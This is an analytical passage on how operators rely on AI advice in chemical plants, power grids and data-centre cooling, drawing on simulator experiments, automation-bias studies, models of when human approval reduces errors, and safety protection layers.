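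Agreement with a recommendation does not show how good an operator's judgement is either. An operator who checks the line loadings before approving a plan clicks the same button as one who approves it unread. Researchers can tell them apart only by recording what each looked at, or by giving both some advice known to be wrong.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

Researchers from Turin, Dublin and several partner organisations studied operators' reliance in a simulated control room. The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and has 80 different alarms. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. They had an hour of training, then an hour for three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each.

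Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe four groups of 23 people. Each group had one more kind of support than the group before:

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | On screen | Yes |

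Each scenario began with a different fault. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed. The pump kept drawing methanol out and the pressure fell, so the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. If the pressure dropped too far, air could enter and form a flammable mixture, or the tank could implode.

In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the third, a temperature controller failed and the manual control for the cooling water did not work either. The participant had to call a supervisor, who sent someone to repair it, and keep the reactor from overheating until the scenario ended. This fault also set off a flood of alarms.

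The advice came from a probabilistic model based on the physical equations of the process. The model checked the data for contradictions, such as an automatic control switched on while the nitrogen flow was too low. It then predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and compared the possible actions by the likelihood and cost of their consequences, with a tank explosion priced at about $1 million. A reinforcement-learning agent proposed a single value, which the software showed only if it fell within the model's recommended range. For the first fault, the advice was to turn off the automatic control and set the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour, with 5.6 as the single value. Participants could receive this advice before the first alarm sounded.

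The simulator recorded how quickly participants reacted, how closely their settings matched those in the procedure and how long the plant took to recover. After each scenario, participants rated their workload on six scales and their awareness of the situation. The awareness ratings show only how aware participants believed they were. The researchers also tested what participants knew by asking them, at three points during each scenario, what was happening, what they planned to do and what outcome they expected.

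### Faster recovery from simple faults

A 2024 analysis by the same team compared 25 people who had the advice with 23 who had only the on-screen procedures. Those with the advice reacted and responded faster in the first two scenarios, but the groups did not differ significantly in the third.

Overall workload did not differ between the groups. Of its six parts, only frustration differed, and it was lower with the advice. The researchers call this a noticeable reduction in workload, which overstates the result. Testing six independent ratings at the usual 5% level gives about a one-in-four chance that at least one will differ by luck alone.

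People with the advice also scored lower on the live awareness questions, especially those about monitoring and intervention, but their ratings of their own awareness were no different. If the live questions measured awareness correctly, these participants did not notice that they understood the situation less well.

Amazu and colleagues analysed 87 of the 92 participants and could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the other aids. Compared with group 3, people with AI advice recovered the plant faster in the first two scenarios and had fewer alarms. In the second scenario, their settings were also more accurate and the consequences were less severe. But the share of people who failed to bring the plant under control did not differ significantly in any scenario. The study also reports better "overall performance" with the advice, but in the first two scenarios that grade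 depends only on recovery time, so it repeats the finding about speed.

In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI advice acknowledged more alarms. Ranking the alarms may have helped more there, since group 2 failed less often than group 1 ($p = 0.034$). This is weak evidence, because the researchers ran 31 tests on these two groups and would expect one or two such results by chance. The evidence that the advice shortened reaction and recovery times is much stronger, with $p$-values below 0.001.

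The effect in the third scenario may have been weak partly because participants had no attention to spare. The supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*). The recommended cooling setting also kept changing, so following it exactly required constant adjustments.

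The observers also saw many participants follow the familiar procedures instead of the advice. Some turned to the advice only when they were running out of time. Several did not notice a suggestion at first, and others skipped steps. People who tried to follow both the procedures and the advice sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the advice. A plant that adds an advice tool without changing its written procedures could expect the same confusion.

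### Two accounts of awareness

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same two groups in more detail. It reports 47 participants but lists groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. Its abstract and conclusion report that the advice increased situation awareness, but its discussion reports lower awareness with the advice, and its introduction warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance.

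Since the data come from the same experiment, the contradiction must come from the choice of measures or from how the researchers interpreted them. The self-rating questionnaire is one possible cause. Its usual score is:

$$\text{awareness} = \text{understanding} - (\text{demand} - \text{supply})$$

Demand is how difficult the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the person has available. Abbas and colleagues print a different formula, demand minus supply. A lower number then means the situation seemed easier, which would raise the usual awareness score. If they used the formula as printed, a reader could take a low score to mean either worse or better awareness.

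Comparisons within the group that had the advice could also have contributed. In this group, people who followed the recommended values more closely scored higher on the live questions, perhaps because attentive participants were better at both. This pattern can occur even if the advice lowers awareness on average. For example, people without advice might score 70, while those with it score 65 if they follow it closely and 55 if they don't. Abbas and colleagues also averaged each person's results over the scenarios for their main comparison, which hides any difference between a simple fault and the alarm flood.

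The live questions are the better evidence, so the advice probably lowered awareness in this experiment. It is less clear that this did any harm, because people who learned the cause and the remedy early had less reason to study the other screens, and they recovered the plant faster.

The experiment also cannot show whether participants relied too heavily on the software, because the researchers treated the recommended settings as optimal and participants had little opportunity to follow bad advice. To test this, the researchers would have to make the software give bad advice, such as recommending the wrong valve, and count how many people followed it.

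A trust questionnaire would not be enough to measure reliance. One participant followed the procedures instead of the AI's advice and failed the task, but gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who had relied on it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the first participant may have believed the advice would have led to a better result.

### What students can show about professionals

Researchers have long tested control-room software on students. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event in a nuclear power plant. The students had backgrounds similar to those of new operators. According to the summary by Abbas and colleagues, errors and decision time each fell by 25% and accuracy rose by 18%. The study did not measure situation awareness.

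Students are useful for finding faults in an interface. In the formaldehyde experiment, one participant accidentally shut down the plant because the emergency button was the same blue as the button for closing a window, a mistake an experienced operator could also make.

The size of the benefit is less likely to carry over to professional operators. Step-by-step advice makes up for knowledge that students lack after an hour of training. An operator who has practised the same fault for years may already know what to do, so the advice would save less time. Professionals also know more signs that a recommendation is wrong, but they may stop looking for these signs after using the tool for a long time.

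The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Novices are easier to recruit, so researchers can use them to test many designs and reserve operators, who are scarce, for the most important results.

Research outside control rooms suggests that professionals resist wrong advice better than lay people, though not completely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence in four, all of which had tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have little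 reason to check the advice. The difference between experts and lay people may therefore come from motivation as much as from expertise.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged teaching situations with an AI's help. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 76%. Both groups made fewer mistakes on such questions without the AI's suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found participants from the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public.

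The most informative test for control rooms would give professional operators deliberately wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a similar experiment in emergency medicine. Thirty-five physicians and advanced practice providers each worked through twelve cases: three without AI, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with a summary and recommendations. The researchers made a quarter of the recommendations wrong on purpose. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often.

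A grid company could run the same test with licensed operators in its training simulator. The test would need fewer wrong recommendations to be realistic. People who get a wrong recommendation in one case out of four soon learn to be careful, while a good tool may give operators months of sound advice before its first mistake.

### People and AI together

Companies that give their operators an AI tool usually hope the two will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, summarise this result along with another meta-analysis, in which AI assistance improved people's performance. Both findings can be true because the second compares people with AI only to people alone.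 If a person is right 70% of the time alone and the AI 85%, a combined score of 80% is better than the person's but worse than the AI's.

Mishra and colleagues tested 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and corrected an error in 9.7%, so overrides did harm about twice as often as they helped. Participants were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

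The AI was right three times out of four, so random overrides would have done harm three times as often as they helped. Participants had some ability to tell wrong advice from right, rejecting 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. This was not enough for their overrides to help more often than they did harm.

People with the same ability to tell right advice from wrong would look much worse at it if the AI were more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time and people rejected right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, they would make nearly 14 harmful overrides for each useful one. A rising share of harmful overrides therefore doesn't show that a utility's operators are getting worse, because the tool may have improved.

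The two kinds of mistake also differ in their consequences. In the car experiment, each counts as one wrong answer. On a grid, rejecting a good plan may require some redispatch, while accepting a bad one may overload a line. At the rates in the experiment, overriding would still be worthwhile if catching an error prevented more than about 2.1 times the harm that an unnecessary override caused.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to divide work between people and an AI. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small model, answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for the majority vote of the human participants. A rule that chose between them according to their confidence reached 69.3%, only 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone.

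People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing between their answers could add little to the AI's accuracy. Even a rule that always picked the correct answer when either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The available rule fell far short of that because the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers rather than by catching its errors. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

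These percentages do not apply to a control room. The participants answered separate questions outside their profession, with little at stake and no plant that responded to their choices. Operators are trained, share a room with colleagues and often have information the software lacks, such as a phone call about a damaged line. Such information is the main reason to think operators could improve on a tool that usually outperforms them. However, the arithmetic of overrides still applies, and a higher combined score still does not show that people catch errors. This limits how far a company can rely on human approval as a safeguard.

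### Losing the practice needed to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can remove the practice people need to take over from it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, including situations they did not foresee, to the operator. The operator must then handle the hardest cases without the routine work that would have kept their skills fresh. They also have to understand quickly what the plant has been doing while they were not controlling it. Amazu and colleagues describe the same problem in modern plants, where operators can spend long periods monitoring and then are suddenly needed when the automation fails.

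Better automation gives operators less practice at handling faults themselves. Suppose a plant has 50 faults a year and a tool gives good advice for 99% of them. If five shifts share the work equally, each shift meets a fault that the tool can't handle about once in ten years. Without special training, an operator could spend a career at the plant and take over from the tool only three or four times.

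The argument applies most directly to automation that acts by itself. When a tool only gives advice, operators still carry out the action and keep some of the practice, but carrying out a recommended switching action does not exercise the skill of finding one. A tool can also teach operators. TenneT's operators can study the same shortlist of plans over many evenings and may learn to recognise good arrangements without help.

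Only tests over a longer period can show which effect is stronger. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose two measurements. The habituation effect compares people who have used a tool for some time with people who are using it for the first time. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost a tool after using it with people who never had it:

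$$\text{skilling effect} = \text{result after losing the tool} - \text{result without ever having it}$$

Suppose operators who never had an advice tool solve 80% of a set of simulated faults, and those who used one for two years solve 70% once it is switched off. The skilling effect is then −10 percentage points. A positive effect would mean that the operators had learned from the tool.

Wang and Baiocchi suggest measuring both effects by introducing the tool to different people at different times and withdrawing it at different times, while some people keep it throughout and others never get it. A utility with several control rooms could do this as it rolls out new software, switching the tool off only in the training simulator so that nobody loses it in live operation.

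Most trials of such tools do not address how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Of 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, over half of them in medicine, only 51 did. The formaldehyde experiment could not show a loss of skill either, because each person used the advice for less than an hour.

### Training, uncertainty and deciding first

Interventions to improve how people rely on advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices. The interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

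In training with faults, operators practise with a tool that sometimes gives wrong advice. The case for this is strong in principle, because mistakes in real use can be too rare to learn from. If a tool is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator receives one a day, a mistake will occur about every three years. A simulator can show ten in an afternoon. The lower automation bias of the Military Academy group is consistent with the idea that training in decision-making helps, but does not prove it, because the group differed from the general public in many other ways. Too many mistakes in training could teach operators to distrust a good tool, so instructors should tell them how often the real tool is wrong and concentrate on how to recognise its mistakes, for instance by comparing the forecast with the latest measurements.

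Showing a tool's confidence helps operators only if the tool is right more often when its confidence is higher. If it is right 95% of the time when it displays high confidence and 60% of the time when it displays low confidence, operators know which recommendations to check more carefully. The confidence scores of the AI that Xu and colleagues tested were about the same whether it was right or wrong, so displaying them would have helped people little.

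Additional detail can make errors harder to catch. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two AI assessments alongside the overall verdict, one based on photographs of the car and one on its technical data. These participants accepted correct advice more often (75% instead of 70%) but rejected wrong advice less often (36% instead of 42%). They treated agreement between the two assessments as proof, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when they agreed. Operators could make the same mistake when a DC and an AC load flow both show a plan as safe but use the same wrong forecast.

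Written explanations did better, raising the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, again because people accepted more of the correct advice. Participants caught 38% of the errors with explanations and 40% without, which is no detectable difference. Explanations may therefore be a good remedy for disuse, but this experiment gives no reason to expect them to protect against a wrong recommendation.

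Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes it harder to accept advice without thinking. Mishra and colleagues report that earlier research found cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but requires more effort. Of the three remedies, it has the most direct evidence, although that evidence does not come from control rooms.

Before seeing the recommendation for the next day's plan, operators could write down which lines they expect to overload and which remedy they would try. They have no time for this in the minutes after a fault, and nobody can search thousands of switching plans by hand. Doing it one evening a week would add little work and preserve some practice. It would also give the company a record of the operator's first judgement, the advice and the final choice. The company could compare this record with the next day's measurements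 to see how often the advice corrected the operator and how often it led the operator to abandon a better idea.

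## Whether human approval makes a recommendation safe

Defenders of recommendation tools often argue that nothing happens until a person approves the advice. The protection this gives a grid or a plant depends on how much authority the software has and whether the operator can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

### Degrees of authority

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a way to describe how a person and a machine share a task. According to MITRE, an American research organisation, they divided the task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree on a ten-level scale. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within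 a limited time. At level 10, it acts alone and ignores the person.

Five degrees cover most of the tools that grid companies, utilities and plant owners use:

| Degree of authority | What the software does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Shows measurements and forecasts | Nothing changes |
| Ranked options | Lists several plans in order | Nothing changes |
| Approval | Proposes one plan, which takes effect only if the operator agrees | Nothing changes |
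| Veto | Carries out a plan unless the operator stops it in time | The plan goes ahead |
| Closed-loop mode | Sends its settings to the equipment directly | The software keeps acting |

An operator who is busy with another alarm delays the action if the software needs approval, but lets it through if the software acts unless vetoed. A veto therefore makes sense where a delay would do more harm than a wrong action. Operators can usually switch the software off in closed-loop mode, but they have to notice a problem first.

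A tool can strongly influence decisions without being able to act on them. GridOptions automates nearly all of the analysis but none of the switching. It also narrows the operator's choice by selecting which 20 to 30 plans to show.

These scales describe who is allowed to act, which may differ from who decides in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in control rooms, agree with fellow researcher David Kaber that such scales may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

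### From advice to direct control

Refineries and chemical plants have used both advisory and closed-loop mode for decades. Their optimisers use a model of the plant to calculate the most profitable temperatures, pressures and flows. In advisory mode, operators enter the new settings by hand, while in closed-loop mode the optimiser sends them to the controllers that run the valves and pumps, within limits that the plant's staff have set.

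A plant owner can start in advisory mode to find errors in the model before connecting it to the equipment. But entering settings by hand is a lot of work. If an optimiser updates 20 settings every hour, operators have to consider 480 changes a day, and the plant gets no savings from better settings they don't enter.

Google's data centres moved from advice to direct control for this reason. Servers produce heat, and the pumps, cooling towers and chillers (refrigeration machines that cool water) that remove it use a lot of electricity. The first version of Google's software, described in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016), recommended settings. Neural networks trained on past sensor data predicted the power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature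 and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommended action would stay within operating limits.

In a live test, the recommendations reduced cooling energy by up to 40%. They also reduced the PUE overhead, the part above 1, by 15%. That reduction would lower a PUE of 1.10 to 1.085, saving about 1.4% of the data centre's total electricity.

Operators told the developers that the advice had taught them better practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but took too much effort to follow. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao reported in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was now directly controlling the cooling in several data centres.

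Every five minutes, the software reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions. It discards low-confidence actions and picks the one that uses the least energy within the safety constraints. The local control system then checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators define the constraints and can return to the conventional control rules at any time. Of the eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list, the human override is the only one that requires a person to act while the system is running.

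Google deliberately kept the software within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. The improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. The difference between 40% and 30% does not show how much the narrower range reduced savings, because the figures come from different comparisons. Evans and Gao illustrated the 40% figure with a day on which staff switched the recommendations on and off, while Gamble and Gao compared the energy used per unit of cooling with a historical baseline.

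Outsiders have had little chance to check either figure. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites criticism that the 40% claim was neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may not reliably predict what another site can achieve.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from two commercial buildings. The researchers tested a similar program with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems. The program and Trane's conventional controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand.

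The program used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at a university's chiller plant and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It kept temperatures and other readings within their limits about as often. The savings grew during the trial, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues say the additional data may explain this, but so may software fixes and autumn weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

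More recent results vary widely. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14–21% in a production data centre in 2025. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09% over conventional control in case studies of a real cooling system. They also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real installations.

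It is unclear who currently controls the cooling in Google's data centres. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that operators review and implement recommendations, which conflicts with Google's 2018 account. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025, compared with 1.54 in an industry survey. Building design and climate also affect PUE, so the difference does not show how much the AI contributes or who controls the cooling.

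*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for the liquid cooling of data centres, sets out a more gradual route to direct control. Its developers plan to test the software on a small physical cooling system, then run it in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where it would calculate actions from live data and log them without carrying them out. It would then control non-critical equipment under supervision. Shadow mode puts nothing at risk, but it cannot show how the equipment would have responded to actions that were not taken.

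### The premises of human approval

The argument that approval makes advice safe has five premises:

1. The operator has time to examine the recommendation.
2. The operator has information that does not come from the same model.
3. The operator is competent to judge the recommendation.
4. The operator is free to refuse it.
5. The operator refuses wrong recommendations and accepts right ones.

These premises hold better for some decisions than for others. One operator may be reviewing a switching plan for the next day, while another has five minutes to relieve an overloaded line after a neighbouring line has failed.

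In the evening, an operator usually has enough time to review the plans but not to conduct an independent study. Half an hour for 20 plans leaves 90 seconds for each, which is enough to compare line loadings but too little to think through an unfamiliar switching sequence. After the fault, the operator may only have time to check one action with a load flow, without comparing it with alternatives. Some events are too fast for a person to approve any action. In the Iberian blackout, 24 seconds passed between the disconnection of the transformer near Granada and the loss of the AC lines to France.

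Frequent decisions also take time, even if each one is easy. Google's software can act 288 times a day, so an operator who spent two minutes on each action would need almost ten hours a day.

In the evening, operators often lack independent information for checking a recommendation. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes how operators validate their decisions in their simulation tool. If the recommendation comes from the same grid model and forecast, this check repeats any errors in them. A second weather forecast or a crew's report from the substation can provide independent information. After a fault, operators have live measurements and no longer depend on yesterday's forecast, but they have little time to compare the measurements with the tool's assumptions.

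Zhang and colleagues' data-centre system has the same weakness. A digital twin tests each possible action and the software selects the best one. An expert can then approve that action, change it or choose a more cautious strategy, but apart from their own experience, they have only the same twin's output to judge it by.

Competence is less of a problem for familiar plans. Grid operators are highly trained and know their own area well, although Marot and colleagues note that learning a different system can take months. Under time pressure, new operators may reason too slowly. Experienced operators recognise a situation quickly but may overlook an unusual detail that could make a recommendation wrong.

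An operator's freedom to refuse a recommendation depends on what else they can do. Hours before a deadline, an operator who rejects a switching plan can still arrange redispatch. Marot and colleagues point out that switching takes effect quickly, but starting a power station can take hours. So five minutes before the deadline, the recommended action may be one of very few left. If company rules make operators justify every refusal to a manager but never an approval, they also have a reason to approve when they have doubts and plenty of time.

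An operator with time, information, training and permission can still approve a bad plan or reject a good one. Participants in the reliance experiments made both mistakes, and both matter when a company assesses whether approval helps.

### When approval adds errors

Let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, $m$ the share of wrong recommendations that the operator misses, and $f$ the share of correct ones that the operator wrongly overrides. Then:

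$$\text{share of bad decisions} = e\,m + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose that 5% of recommendations are wrong, and that the operator misses 20% of these and overrides 3% of the correct ones:

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 3.85\%$$

Operator approval reduces the share of bad decisions, which would be 5% without an operator. Most of the remaining bad decisions come from the operator overriding recommendations.

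Now suppose that the operator checks recommendations with the same flawed twin that produced them. Three-quarters of the wrong recommendations come from errors in the twin, such as an outdated line limit, and the check cannot reveal any of those. The operator still catches 80% of the rest. The share of missed errors is then $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 80\%$, and the result is:

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 6.85\%$$

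This is worse than having no operator. With these overrides, approval reduces bad decisions only if the operator catches more than 57% of wrong recommendations.

The calculation assumes that every wrong override does harm and that every error the operator catches leads to a good decision. The first assumption is too strict for many evening plans, because rejecting a good plan may only mean paying for some redispatch. If only one in five wrong overrides does harm, the share of bad decisions falls to 4.57% with the flawed check and 1.57% with the independent one. After a fault, a wrong override is more likely to leave a line overloaded, so the figures that count every wrong override as harmful are closer to the truth.

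Human approval is harder to justify when the tool is more accurate. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and the operator with the independent check behaves as before, 3.17% of decisions are bad, about three times as many as without the operator. The company could keep the benefit of approval by requiring it only where an error would be serious or where the tool is known to be less reliable, such as on days with unusual weather.

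*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses a related calculation to argue for combining people and AI. If a person notices 80% of the hazards in a laboratory, an AI system notices 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss only $0.2 \times 0.3 = 6\%$ of the hazards. But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, both miss 20%, and using the AI catches no additional hazards.

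Radpour says correlated errors are the most dangerous, for example when people defer to wrong advice, but he expects an advisory system's errors to be largely independent of human lapses. The reliance experiments give reason to doubt this, since even experts often adopted an AI's wrong answers. Radpour's figures also leave out false alarms, which correspond to the wrong overrides that cause most of the problems in the grid example.

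### Ben Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed algorithms, and that they shift blame from the agencies and vendors behind an algorithm to the staff who use it.

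The same can happen in a control room. If the grid model contains an outdated line limit, an operator may approve a plan that overloads the line. The log would show that a person approved the plan, even though the operator's only check used the same wrong limit. Marot and colleagues want operators to remain responsible for the grid. If they do, the grid company has to give them the time and information to find the errors they will be held responsible for.

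Green's evidence comes from government settings such as courts, where staff may never learn whether a decision was right. Grid operators can compare a plan with measurements the next day, so they have a better chance of learning which recommendations to distrust. These comparisons help only with errors that occur often enough to learn from.

The best reply to Green is that people catch what the model does not represent, and the trials by Luo and colleagues support this. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation violated a constraint, but found it very difficult to list all the constraints in advance. After many discussions, the program had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. The researchers had to revise some of these with Trane and the managers, because some combinations left no permitted action and some limits were so tight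 that the conventional controller broke them too.

A grid operator who knows that the only available crew is at another substation will reject a plan that needs that crew, even if the plan keeps line loadings low. The operator may catch nearly all errors of this kind but almost none caused by a wrong line limit. Whether approval helps therefore depends on which errors the tool makes most often.

The reply is a good reason to involve people, but not to have them approve every action. In the two buildings, the managers' knowledge mainly reached the program as constraints that applied to every decision. Approval is more useful for knowledge that changes from day to day. A grid company can separate lasting knowledge from day-to-day knowledge by recording why operators refuse plans. If the same reason keeps coming up, developers can add it to the software, as TenneT's operators and others have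 helped them do.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. For a grid company, that would mean measuring what share of wrong recommendations its operators miss and what share of correct ones they override, instead of assuming figures such as 20% and 3%.

### Evidence for and against several options

GridOptions shows operators several plans instead of a single recommendation to approve. The computer scientist Tim Miller called this kind of support evaluative AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In his proposal, the software gives evidence for and against each option, including those the person already has in mind.

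Suppose an operator wants to keep every busbar coupler closed tomorrow and pay for redispatch. A conventional tool would show only the plan it recommends, which is to split one substation. An evaluative tool would show that the operator's plan costs €40,000 but needs no switching. It would also show that splitting the substation avoids this cost but overloads a line if solar output exceeds the forecast by more than 8%, so the operator would know to check the solar forecast.

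AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, is developing AI support for power grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include TenneT, RTE and the Swiss railway company SBB. In the project's framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to divide authority:

- Under full human control, the software analyses information and may suggest options, but the operator carries out every action.
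- In joint decision-making, both the operator and the software can act, and they have to exchange information about who is doing what.
- Under full AI control, the operator directs automated functions that are simple to understand, and can take over in detail if they fail.

GridOptions, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe as an application of evaluative AI, works only under full human control. They recommend exploring the other arrangements only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

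However, GridOptions does not yet let users enter their own plan and compare it with the software's, which is an important part of Miller's proposal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list this as a future improvement. For now, all the options come from one search and all the evidence comes from one grid model and forecast, so comparing the plans will not reveal an error that they share.

Under the framework, the tool could also alert operators when it recommends an action they have not seen before, or prompt them to check whether a plan fits what they know about the grid. It could show operators patterns in their own decisions, so that they notice their biases. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also consider uncertainty estimates necessary, because operators need them to judge how far to trust the tool.

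TenneT has put a table of alternative plans into a working control room, and the tool's developers have calculated how much such plans reduce line loading. Neither the deployment nor the calculations show whether operators make fewer mistakes with several options than with a single recommendation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the approach to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they base this on how the tool works, not on tests with operators.

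Experiments from other fields may not settle whether human approval makes a recommendation safe. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team, which differ in features such as how members depend on one another and who leads. They question whether findings from one type apply to another.

A grid company could test its operators with deliberately wrong advice in the training simulator, giving some of them one recommendation and others several options with evidence. It would have to count both the wrong plans that operators accept and the good plans that they reject. Suppose that 5% of the tool's plans are wrong. With the evidence, operators miss 50% of the wrong plans instead of 80%, but the larger choice leads them to reject 5% of good plans instead of 3%. If every wrong rejection does harm, the share of bad decisions rises from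 6.85% to 7.25%, even though the operators catch more of the tool's errors.

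## Safeguards that do not depend on the model

Operators will sometimes approve a bad recommendation, so industrial plants also have safeguards that work regardless of the recommendation and, in some cases, without the operator. Chemical engineers have a method for calculating how many of these safeguards a hazard requires.

### Control and protection

Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* uses a distillation column as its main example. A reboiler heats the liquid in the column, and vapour leaves at the top. If the valve on the vapour line closes too far, the pressure rises and the column can burst.

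Several safeguards can act as the pressure rises. The basic process control system adjusts the vapour valve to keep the pressure at its set value. If that fails, an alarm prompts the operator to act. At a higher pressure, an automatic shutdown cuts off the fuel to the reboiler. A relief valve can also open and send vapour to a flare, where it burns. A spring holds the relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes the spring's force, so the valve needs no electricity, sensors or software.

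The shutdown is part of a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves. Three sensors measure the pressure in the column, and the system acts when any two read too high, so a single faulty sensor can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause one. To shut down, the system closes two fuel valves, either of which is enough to stop the heating. If the shutdown relied on the control system's sensor instead, that sensor sticking at a normal reading would disable both the control system and the shutdown.

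### How much protection a hazard needs

An independent protection layer is a safeguard that works even if the control system and the advice behind it have failed. According to Purdue University, it must be designed for the specific hazard, be independent of the cause and of the other layers, reduce the risk at least tenfold, and be auditable. Training and preventive maintenance do not count as protection layers. An operator's response to an alarm counts only if the alarm sounds in a place that is always staffed, the operator has a procedure and training for it, and about 20 minutes remain to act.

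A safety integrity level (SIL) expresses how reliably an automatic safety function works when the plant needs it:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

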